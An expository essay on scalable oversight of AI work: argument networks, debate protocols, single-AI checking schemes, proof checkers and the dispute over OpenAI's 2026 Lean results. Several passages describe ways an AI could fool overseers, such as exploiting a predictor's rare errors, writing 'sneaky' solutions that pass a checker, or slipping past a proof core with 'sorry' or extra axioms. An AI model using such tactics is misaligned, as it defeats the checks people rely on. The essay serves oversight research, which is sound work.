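### Wentworth's objections

Barstad defended the proposal in the comments on a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). Wentworth thinks that people who outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves usually get poor results. He gives the example of his uncle in the septic business, who hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app was a mess. Another commenter pointed out that a non-programmer can notice that an app is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, but replied that it takes a programmer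 to tell which developers are competent.

He raised a similar objection to argument networks. If people lack the expertise to judge a step, and perhaps don't realise it, an accurate prediction of their answers is useless. He saw no way to tell from the scheme whether they were judging correctly.

In reply to Wentworth, Barstad said that it depends on which people and which steps. The score function can ignore reviewers who are easy to fool. A capable AI can search a huge number of possible arguments for the few whose steps a person can judge in one sitting. Groups that struggled to split up hard problems, such as those in the relay experiment, had no such help. If the steps are too hard for people to judge, an AI should be able to find arguments for both sides that they are predicted to agree with, which would show up as wiggle room.

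That last point works for reviewers who are confused, but not for reviewers who are consistently wrong. Wentworth objected that a score function can avoid rewarding contradictory conclusions and still reward false ones, and Barstad accepted this. Suppose the notes given to reviewers wrongly state that whole numbers in Java have no upper limit. The network for "always correct" then scores well, while the network for "sometimes fails" scores badly because people reject its second step. The system supports a false claim even though there is no wiggle room.

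Barstad's answer is to test conclusions as well as compare them. Claims about the world are closely connected, so a false belief usually leads to other false conclusions that are easy to check. Using the faulty notes, an AI could argue that adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 in Java gives a positive number, and a one-line program would prove it wrong. Barstad compares a score function that misleads people only about things they can't test to a bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons, which is harder to make than one that never leaks. If score functions lose points for extra code, an AI that adds special exceptions should lose to one that doesn't.

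The comparison is convincing for a bias that an AI has to write into the score function, but much less so for mistakes that people make without any help. Those mistakes reach the score function through the predictor, whose own code doesn't count towards the limit, and they can also be simple and general. Suppose people tend to assume that an AI that has behaved well so far will continue to do so. An argument that it will still behave well once nobody can switch it off would then score well, while an argument for the opposite would not, and nobody could safely test which is right.

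Wentworth also asked how people could get an AI to state when human judgement is reliable, and how they would know that it had done so accurately. Barstad proposed searching for contradictions among all the permitted score functions. Wentworth had already criticised a similar suggestion from another commenter, which was to outsource the plan for checking some work and then check the plan. He compared this to a client who commissions a drawing without understanding lines or geometry. She would do better to draw some lines herself than to make increasingly abstract plans. People who set limits for score functions are better placed than that client because they can see whether contradictions appear. But they still have to judge which limits rule out misleading arguments, and this requires some of the expertise they were short of in the first place.

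Barstad also has doubts about feasibility. One small inference may refer to so many unfamiliar concepts that a person needs a very long time to understand it, and some arguments may not split into steps that people can follow. Barstad is cautiously optimistic, partly because the scheme would be useful even if it worked for only a small share of arguments, but wouldn't rely on it alone.

### What the predictor has to get right

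AI developers already train models to predict which of two answers people will prefer. An argument network needs much more from its predictor, and even a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it would have predicted that most people who read a wrong AI explanation would accept its verdict. Accurate predictions of human judgement are therefore worth having only once the questions, templates and choice of reviewers make that judgement reliable.

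In recent tests of AI checkers, *Graph of Verification* measured whether a model could find the error in a calculation, and *LEAD* (2026) measured whether a model could choose the right move in a puzzle. Neither measured whether a model can tell which errors a person would miss. A model excellent at arithmetic may be poor at this, because it has to predict people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. Ought's judges gave very different scores to the same few lines, which suggests that a group's verdict will be easier to predict than one person's answer.

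Average accuracy is not enough either, because the AI that writes the network benefits from the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly predicts that people would accept one in a thousand bad steps, and the AI drafts 10,000 versions of a bad step, about ten would get through, and the AI needs only one. The sneaky solutions in OpenAI's experiment developed similarly, as the model learned to write solutions that its checker would pass.

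The best test would be to show people steps an AI has written to get a high score, and compare their answers with the predictions. Barstad is reluctant to do this with very capable systems, because they might manipulate the people who read their work. The proposed alternatives are to start with steps written by people, to keep reviewers away from the people who operate the AI, and to trust a prediction only when several differently built predictors agree. Two AIs could also bet on how people will answer, each winning points by challenging the other's overconfident bets. These measures would help, but a predictor can do well on steps written by people and still fail on steps an AI has designed to exploit it.

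### The human work that remains

Barstad expects that people may sometimes need 30 to 60 minutes to judge a single step, because they have to learn its terms and check that they understand it. For some code, reviewing every step by hand might take orders of magnitude longer than writing the code by hand. Barstad accepts this because people would hardly ever review every step. They would still have to judge steps to train the predictor, test it, and write the templates, questions and limits.

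Testing alone could take a lot of time. Suppose an organisation wants to be 95 per cent sure that the predictor is wrong about no more than one step in a thousand. The predictor would have to judge about 3,000 randomly chosen steps without a mistake. If five people each spend half an hour on every step, the test takes 7,500 hours of their time. Reviewing a 200-step tree directly would take them 500 hours, so the test takes as long as reviewing fifteen trees.

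Meeting a target of one mistake in a hundred takes only about 300 steps and 750 hours. But if the predictor really is wrong that often, and its mistakes are independent, only 13 per cent of 200-step networks will have no wrong predictions, compared with 82 per cent if it makes one mistake in a thousand.

The test also applies only to steps like those in the sample. An organisation that moves from sorting programs to encryption, or switches to an AI that writes differently, has to repeat at least part of the work. The templates and rules last longer, but each new program still needs a specification that a person has written or read. Building a predictor would therefore save nothing for someone with a single program to check, but it might save a great deal for a company that checks hundreds of similar programs, provided the company keeps testing the predictor on the steps its AI actually writes.

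## Letting an opponent choose which steps to check

Someone with a single program to check can't justify building a predictor, but they could have a second AI look for a faulty step and then judge only that step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debates of this kind. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

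### Following one branch

Suppose a balanced step tree has 1,024 leaves, and each step above the leaves rests on two steps below it. Alice, the AI that wrote the tree, defends it. Bob, a second AI, attacks the top claim and must say either that one of its two premises is false or that both are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. If Bob names a premise, the dispute moves down to that step and he chooses again. Bob can reach any leaf in ten choices, because ten choices between two premises have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible outcomes. A person then judges the one step that Alice and Bob still disagree about.

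Judging the whole tree would mean checking 1,024 leaves and 1,023 inferences. Even someone who reads every inference on the way down reads only eleven steps. Each time the tree doubles in size, Bob needs one more choice, so he needs twenty for a million leaves.

In the tree for binary search, Bob goes from step 1 to step 5, then to step 10, the false claim about the average. He can then give values of low and high that cause the overflow, so a reviewer who would have accepted step 10 at first reading now has a specific sum to check.

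Naming a step also commits the critic to it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long and a critic who says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. If the lemma turns out to be sound, the critic has lost and can't move on to another page. The judge can also take everything before the lemma as given, since the critic has accepted it.

A dispute about code can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function through that input. The critic objects to one line of the trace, which calls a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only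 has to look up the version number.

Debate can also settle claims when there is no obvious place to look for a mistake. Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half too.

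| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 15 in 0–49, 11 in 50–99 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 2 in 75–86, 3 in 87–99 | 87–99 |
| 87–99 | 3 | 1 in 87–92, 2 in 93–99 | 93–99 |
| 93–99 | 2 | 1 in 93–95, 1 in 96–99 | 93–95 |
| 93–95 | 1 | 1 in 93, 0 in 94–95 | 93 |

Alice now has to claim that 93 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 3 × 31. The judge has checked six additions and one number without counting any primes.

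Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They treat the claim as the result of many simple yes-or-no operations and count the yes-or-no answers the judge reads. For a tree with 1,024 inputs and ten levels, eleven are enough, and no method can use fewer than ten if the result depends on every input. A chain of 1,024 operations, each using the previous result, has far more levels, but the judge still reads at most thirteen answers if one debater writes down every result and the other points to one. These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and a step in a real argument takes more reading than a yes or a no.

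### Relying on the opponent and the judge

The saving depends on Bob finding the flaw and on the person judging the disputed step correctly. If Bob finds the flaw in 95 per cent of false trees and the person judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time, 14.5 per cent of false trees pass. Adding judges takes little extra work when there is only one step to judge. If nine people vote and err independently, they miss the flaw less than once in a thousand times, and nearly all the remaining false acceptances happen because Bob missed the flaw.

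When a claim is true, Bob can still win if the judges reject a sound step, so he will look for the step they are most likely to get wrong. The average rate of false alarms therefore no longer matters much. If 60 per cent of judges would wrongly reject one of the 2,047 steps, Bob can steer the debate to that step, and a majority of nine judges will reject it 73 per cent of the time. Alice can try to prevent this by explaining the step or splitting it further.

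Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can show whether this is true for a given kind of question. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which helps a debater who tells them what they want to hear. A judge might also change sides after every statement, so that whoever speaks last wins. Researchers can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate.

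The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they may make the same mistakes, as they did in *LEAD*, so a different model of similar ability might make a better opponent.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple debate using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two programs, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels to support it. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time, but its win rate fell to 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance. An AI that defends a step tree should likewise have to write down its argument before the opponent starts, so that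 it can't change the argument to suit each objection.

Zhang and colleagues summarise three later experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, with people or language models as judges. These compared debate with a single AI that argues for an answer and responds to questions. When the single AI had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with two AIs arguing for opposing answers. In one experiment, many human judges went wrong because the single debater had obscured the relevant evidence. This supports having an opponent, but picking the better of two answers is easier for the debaters than finding one bad line in a long proof. Testing this on step trees would require planting faults in them and measuring how often the opponent finds a fault and how often the judge then recognises it.

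### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob could win the prime-counting debate because he could count the primes in any range himself. Suppose instead that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She splits its possible divisors into ten ranges and says that none contains a divisor. Bob picks a range, she splits it into ten smaller ones, and so on.

Bob can be practically certain that Alice is wrong, because a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test shows whether a number is prime. But the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them for numbers this large. Widely used encryption depends on this difficulty. Bob therefore has to guess which range to choose, and if he picks one without a divisor, everything Alice says about it is true and she wins. Alice doesn't know where the divisors are either, so she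 can't reveal the flaw.

An argument can be wrong somewhere among its many steps even though neither side can say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments had appeared in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

Software could have the same problem. Suppose the records of a messaging system show that it loses about one message in a million, but no one can reproduce the loss. Alice uses a tree of 2,000 steps to argue that the system never loses a message. Both debaters know that some step is false. If the opponent could make the program fail on demand, they could trace that run and repeatedly halve the trace until they found the bad line.

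Changing the rules doesn't help. If Bob loses whenever he can't name the false step, Alice can win with a false claim. If he can win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, he can win against any long argument, including a sound one.

### Making the AI write everything out

One solution is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analysed a protocol that does this:

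1. Alice writes down every step of the computation or argument.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and decides whether the step is right. If it is, Alice wins.

They prove that the honest side can always win with little more work than it takes to carry out the computation once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. The same is true if Alice has to find the solution herself, provided she can also write a full argument that people could check, given enough time.

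This rules out Alice's trick with the 600-digit number, because she would need a line for every possible divisor, and nobody could write that many. If Alice can write an argument out in full, Bob can check it one line at a time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls this requirement a significant sacrifice, because a coding AI would have to document how and why every piece of its program works. It adds very little human work, though, since the AI does the writing and the opponent reads it all. The more serious limit is that some true claims may have no argument short enough to write out.

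The proof also assumes that both AIs can accurately predict how people would judge any step. This matters most in training, where people settle some of the disputes. After training, the debate runs without people, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object.

When people disagree about a step, the protocol has to change, because there is no single answer to predict. In one example, Alice, an AI, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She also has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study has a clear flaw, say three quarters. If Bob disputes the estimate, a large group of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

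Suppose that changing the chance of a "yes" to each question by at most 1 percentage point changes the chance of a "yes" at the end by less than K points. The number of human judgments needed then grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. The constants in the proof are much too large for practical use. Even when K is 1, the share of judges who answer "yes" has to be within one part in 600 of Alice's estimate, and measuring it that precisely takes about 20 million judgments. The protocol then accepts true claims at least 60 per cent of the time and false ones at most 40 per cent, so it needs dozens of repetitions to be reliable.

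K can also be large. If a conclusion depends on 1,024 uncertain judgments all going the same way, K could be about 1,024, which would make the number of judgments a million times larger. The simpler protocol therefore suits code better, where reviewers who understand a step should agree on whether it is right.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper on obfuscation, doesn't require the whole argument in writing. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

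1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program compares these with Bob's earlier probability. Alice scores points if the two are inconsistent and she said correctly which way the earlier one was off.
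5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice scores points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she said.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. Alice has to pick a subclaim, and her pick is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only 10 points too low. If she splits that subclaim into ten more, with any flaw in it just as hard to find, his next estimates are only about 1 point off. Alice scores very little because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

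Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice is guaranteed a certain average score in this game, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. They also prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that keeps her average score roughly proportional to how often her answers are right. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but he doesn't have to solve problems that are too hard for her. Each debate uses human judgment only in the last round.

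Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A number ρ measures this. If each subclaim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If the claim needed all of 100 studies to be right, ρ would be 100.

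An unstable argument can make Alice lose with a true claim, but it can't make Bob lose to a false one, so someone who worries mainly about false acceptances might find it acceptable. Step trees for code and mathematics are close to the worst case, because most steps need every one of their premises. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, each step needs both of its premises, so ρ is 2. An honest Alice is then guaranteed a score of only 1/2,048, in a game whose last round alone is worth up to 1 point. An Alice who is right half the time may score up to half of that guaranteed score, plus a small margin that Bob can reduce by working harder.

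That margin has to be smaller than 1/4,096 to tell the two apart. Bob's work grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin this small multiplies his work by about 17 million. His work also grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim per step. Each debate still uses very little human judgment, but measuring so small a difference in scores could take very many debates. The method looks more promising for arguments that combine many pieces of evidence than for proofs, where a single false step invalidates the whole argument.

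An earlier version of the proof defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, which made the main theorem incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026.

### Doing without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth. They designed protocols that use a single AI, which nobody has to trust. The simplest one for human judgments works like this:

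1. The AI lists every question a person would have to answer in a full review, along with the answers it expects. It sends the checking software a short code calculated from the list. It can't later change an entry without the software noticing.
2. The AI gives a cryptographic proof that the claim follows if the listed answers are right. The software can check this proof without reading the list.
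3. The software picks some entries at random, and people answer those questions. If any of their answers differs from the AI's, the software rejects the claim.

The protocol requires a robust conclusion, one that stays the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. The number of questions people must answer depends on that share, not on whether the list has ten thousand questions or ten million. If errors in 1 per cent of the answers can't change the conclusion, a false claim requires errors in more than 1 per cent, and having people answer 299 questions chosen at random will reveal at least one of those errors 95 per cent of the time.

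This version is secure only against an AI that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a version that is secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but it needs more questions when some depend on the answers to others. If the database's entries follow a suitable mathematical formula, they need only one look-up and no robustness, for the same reason that the random matrix test works, but people's judgments are unlikely to follow such a formula.

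Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI protocol can reduce the number of judgments needed on every kind of problem. If the result depends on every answer being right, someone has to check every answer. A step tree usually depends on every leaf being right, which is why random checks of a timetable with a single clash took so long.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This does little for a step tree, because three wrong answers about the same leaf can still change the result. If five people answer for each of 1,024 leaves, there are 5,120 answers, and it would take about 5,100 random checks to be 95 per cent sure of finding one of those three. An opponent who knows where the fault is can point to it, which is a good reason to keep the opponent when the argument is a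 proof. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) examines whether a protocol could use human judgments more efficiently without assuming that any AI is truthful.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the analyses of doubly-efficient debate and of the single-AI protocols both define correctness by human judgment. The proofs guarantee that the result matches what people would have said if they had judged every step. If people would have accepted the mistake in step 10 of the binary search, the result can include that mistake and still meet the guarantee. In debate, Bob can try to change their minds with an example, but the proofs don't depend on this.

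## Giving the steps to a proof checker

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people don't have to judge the steps themselves. Given an accurate description of Java's numbers, it would have rejected step 10 of the binary search. People still have to read the statement being proved. It is far shorter than the proof but can be hard to read, and in August 2026 a dispute broke out over one of OpenAI's machine-checked results.

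### A small core that checks every step

Proof checkers usually come inside larger packages called proof assistants, which add tools for writing proofs and a library of earlier ones. Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq are well-known examples. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, goes through a short proof from HOL Light's library. The theorem is that dividing m by n leaves a remainder of m exactly when n is 0 or m is smaller than n. (HOL Light counts the remainder on division by 0 as m itself.)

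The proof is one line that names four earlier theorems and passes them to a search tool, which works out how to combine them. One theorem covers the case where n is 0. Otherwise, by a second theorem, the remainder is always smaller than n, so m can equal its remainder only if m is smaller than n. A third theorem gives the converse. In a step tree, this would be one step with four premises, each with its own proof down to the axioms.

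Neither the search tool nor an AI has to be reliable, because a small core program checks whatever they propose, and only that program can accept a theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that Lean reduces a proof to a form that its core compares with the stated theorem, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it. An author can still get around the core's check by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof, adding extra axioms, or handing part of the checking to compiled code outside the core. Readers can search for all of these without understanding the proof.

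The core itself could have a bug. Bernstein chose HOL Light partly because its core looked smaller and simpler than the others, and he has become more worried about bugs since. His tools sometimes complete steps that he has never thought through. A tool that tries many routes to a proof could hit a bug by chance, and an author who wants the theorem to be true has little reason to look closely. An AI trained to get proofs accepted would try many more routes than Bernstein's tools do. One defence is to check the proof again with a second core that different people wrote. Lean's *Comparator*, a program that checks finished Lean proofs, offers this as an option.

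### Answers that carry their own evidence

A program's user may not need proof that it always works. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with evidence that a much simpler program can check. For example, when asked for the largest number that divides both 252 and 198, an ordinary program returns only 18, while a certifying one also returns the numbers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

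The checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. As with the timetable checker, it doesn't matter how the program found its answer.

A negative answer can come with evidence too. When binary search fails to find a key, it could return the two neighbouring positions that the key would fall between. A search for 20 in the array 3, 8, 8, 15, 21, 40 would return positions 3 and 4, which hold 15 and 21. The checker then needs only two comparisons, because if 15 is less than 20 and 21 is greater, 20 can't be anywhere in the sorted array.

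Someone still has to establish that the evidence is enough and that the checker is right, but the checker may be only a few lines long, and a proof assistant can verify it once. CompCert, a verified compiler, uses this approach for register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. An unverified program proposes an arrangement, and a verified checker confirms that it is safe.

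The method has two limits. A failed check shows that an answer is wrong but doesn't supply a correct one, so it is little help to a medical device that has to act immediately. Many claims also lack short evidence. No small set of numbers can show that a messaging system will never lose a message, so a claim like that needs a proof about the program.

### What verified software used to cost

The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, the kernel (the central part) of an operating system. Its developers reported in 2009 that it had about 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine for tools and libraries that other projects could use and eleven for seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years, so even without counting the tools and libraries, the proof took five times as much work as the program.

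CompCert translates C into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, roughly three quarters of them proof and a seventh the compiler itself. Both projects needed specialists, which made each person-year expensive.

Verified code seems to have been very reliable. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, mentions researchers who found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, and says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code. The seL4 team still tests its kernel. Gerwin Klein, a team member, told Paulson that they test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified functions to confirm that these do what the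 team intended, which the proof alone can't show.

Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer, recorded how long he took to write computer-checked proofs for four of his own results. His times give a better idea of what one person could do just before AI took over much of this work.

| Result | Proof assistant | Calendar time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging data with "control bits" | HOL Light | 2 weeks | 2,150 lines |
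| Estimating the security of lattice cryptography | HOL Light | 3.5 weeks | 9,951 lines |
| Speed of a method for finding common divisors | HOL Light | 3.7 weeks | A 3,711-line script that prints the proofs |
| Correcting errors with Goppa codes | Lean | 15 days | 3,632 lines |
| The same Goppa results again | HOL Light | 12 days | 9,317 lines |

Bernstein was also doing other things in those weeks, so the times are upper limits. They come to roughly two to three and a half days per page for the three results that had an ordinary written proof. He quotes a standard estimate from 2008 of a week per page. The rest of the work on the four papers took about a year, and he considers a few extra weeks per paper acceptable.

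The Goppa result shows the benefit of those weeks of work. Bernstein posted a proof in March 2022. Five months later, Hovav Shacham asked how Bernstein had obtained one of the steps, and an entire lemma turned out to be false. Bernstein wrote a longer proof by hand, then had two proof assistants check it.

These results come from one skilled author who already understood the proofs. Bernstein estimates that two more of his papers would each need a few months, because the libraries lack the background those proofs rely on. He also warns that line count is a poor guide to effort, since he copied and pasted a great deal and wrote scripts that produced thousands of lines.

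### What AI changed

A benchmark published in September 2025 tested general-purpose language models on 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and a machine-checked proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in many small steps automatically, while Lean requires more of the proof to be written out. These figures are a year old, and later results in mathematics suggest that the Lean figure understates what current systems can do.

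On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten long-standing open problems (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*) and released a Lean proof for each. An unreleased version of its Astra model had produced them. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes. According to noze, the repository's records show that the work took one week.

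Bernstein took 15 days to write the Lean proofs for the Goppa paper, which total 0.19 megabytes. At that rate, one person would need about four and a half years to write 20.6 megabytes. This is only a rough estimate, since file size is as crude a measure as line count. In May 2025 Bernstein guessed that automatic tools would be able to do most or all of his proof writing by the end of the decade, which now looks too cautious.

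OpenAI put the computing cost at less than $2,000. Willison (2026) reads this as the cost per problem, while noze reports it as the total for all ten. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems the model failed to solve, so the ten results don't give a success rate.

Some mathematicians now plan for AIs to write formal proofs. Tau Ceti, a new library of formal mathematics, accepts only AI-written material, while people direct and review the plans for what to include. If AIs write the proofs and proof checkers verify them, people are left to decide what to prove and to confirm that the formal statement matches what they intended.

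### The part that people still read

The audit surface of a machine-checked result is the part a person must still read, mainly the specification and its definitions. A mistake there triggers no warning, because the checker will confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement.

A specification can be too weak. Ladkin (2019) gives the extreme case in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, where the specification is a statement that is always true. Every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. A less obvious case would be a specification for binary search that requires only that any position returned holds the key, because a function that always returns −1, meaning "not found", satisfies it.

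A definition can also be wrong. If the formal description of Java treats an `int` as a whole number of any size, the checker accepts step 10. The missing premise is then hidden in that definition, where a reviewer may be even less likely to look for it.

Notation can also mislead readers. Bernstein notes that when a and b are whole numbers, a/b in Lean means the result rounded down, and Lean allows b to be 0. A mathematician who reads c = a/b will conclude that b isn't 0, since the expression would otherwise make no sense. But Lean hasn't checked that b isn't 0 unless the author stated it separately.

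Careful projects make these mistakes too. Kallel and El Louadi describe one in Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about how densely spheres can fill space. According to the theorem, the density within a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. Thomas Hales, who led the project, established a version in which c could be different for each packing, but in the intended statement one c works for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

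Language models have often got specifications wrong. VERINA, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks published in May 2025, tested whether a model's specification allowed every correct output and ruled out wrong ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the original test, wrote such a specification for 51 per cent of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but a model that can prove almost anything will also prove that its program meets a bad specification.

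A proof assistant can help with some of this. An AI can prove that a specification rejects a function that always returns −1, or that a new definition agrees with the one in the standard library. After the second kind of proof, people who trust the library no longer have to read the new definition. But a machine can't confirm that a formal statement matches an informal question until someone writes the question formally, and then a person has to judge whether that version is right. Kallel and El Louadi call this the grounding regress.

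Preparing the statements for readers also takes time. Bernstein's Goppa paper has about five and a half pages of ordinary theorems and proofs. After finishing the proofs, he spent a week on an appendix that discusses the risks of proof checkers and includes 25 pages comparing the paper's statements and definitions with the formal versions. That week was about a quarter of the time he spent on the two sets of formal proofs, and every sceptical reader still has to go through the 25 pages.

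### Ten results and one dispute

OpenAI deliberately made its audit surface small. The repository keeps the statements in separate files. There are twelve files for the ten results because some results have more than one main theorem. Kallel and El Louadi found that these files total 55.6 kilobytes, so the proofs are 379 times as long as the statements. They counted the lines in only one file. If the others have the same average line length, the twelve files have about 1,700 lines, or 34 pages.

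They also counted 218 definitions that the files introduce for themselves.

| Statement | Local definitions | What some of them define |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 | |
| Closest vector problem | 40 | Turing machines and the class of problems called NP |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 | Property (T) and the group von Neumann algebra |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 | |
| A non-sofic group | 3 | |
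| All twelve files | 218 | |

A reader who trusts Lean's library can accept its definitions but has to compare each of these 218 with the term's usual meaning. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using the library's definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the files longer.

Noze described the repository on the day of publication and also reported twelve statements, only the three standard axioms, and no unfinished proofs in the ten main files. The separate statement files leave the proofs out and have the word "sorry" in their place. Both accounts report that the repository lists its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents did the recorded review. Kallel and El Louadi counted the bytes and definitions themselves, but they say that anyone can reproduce the counts from the repository.

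Problems soon emerged with the fourth result. The mathematician Alain Connes had conjectured that a group can be recovered from an algebra built from it if the group has property (T), a form of rigidity, and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI claimed to have found infinitely many different groups of this kind with the same algebra, which would disprove the conjecture.

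Within a day, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups fail the condition about conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. People then discovered that the critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website and that an AI seemed to have written the critique. Some participants asked language models which side was right. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the dispute was unresolved four weeks later, and there was no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it means.

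They suggest that reading the statement wouldn't have settled this dispute, because the doubt is about whether certain lemmas apply to the groups that OpenAI constructed. But a proof checker is designed to rule out that kind of doubt. They also say that the statement includes the condition about conjugates and defines it in the standard way. If they are right and the checker has no relevant bug, the groups meet the condition, regardless of any doubts about the lemmas. A real mistake would have to be in another definition. For example, the statement's version of property (T) considers only spaces up to a certain size, and an expert would have to decide whether that matters. An expert who read the 223 lines and approved all 22 definitions could therefore have come close to ending the argument.

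Other evidence makes it more likely that the conjecture is false, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's statement is faithful. Kallel and El Louadi count at least three independent AI-generated counterexamples. Noze mentions one by Shuoxing Zhou, who worked partly with a different OpenAI model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released Astra in September, it was still presenting the model's results on long-standing problems.

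Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at equal distances. On the day of the announcement, leading mathematicians published a version of the proof that people had checked. The comparison is imperfect because these mathematicians had a head start. OpenAI had asked for their help and, according to noze, had sent them the proof privately beforehand.

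Kallel and El Louadi conclude that machine checking moves the burden of verification onto experts without reducing it, but their measurements don't support the claim that the burden is no smaller. They think the right reader could read the 223 lines in an afternoon, although certifying them might take days. Refereeing OpenAI's 249-page manuscript would surely take longer, and nobody has timed either task. Their point about who can do the reading is better supported. The reader must know von Neumann algebras, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on another organisation's claim. Few people meet all three requirements, and writing proofs faster doesn't increase their number.

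### Two old objections

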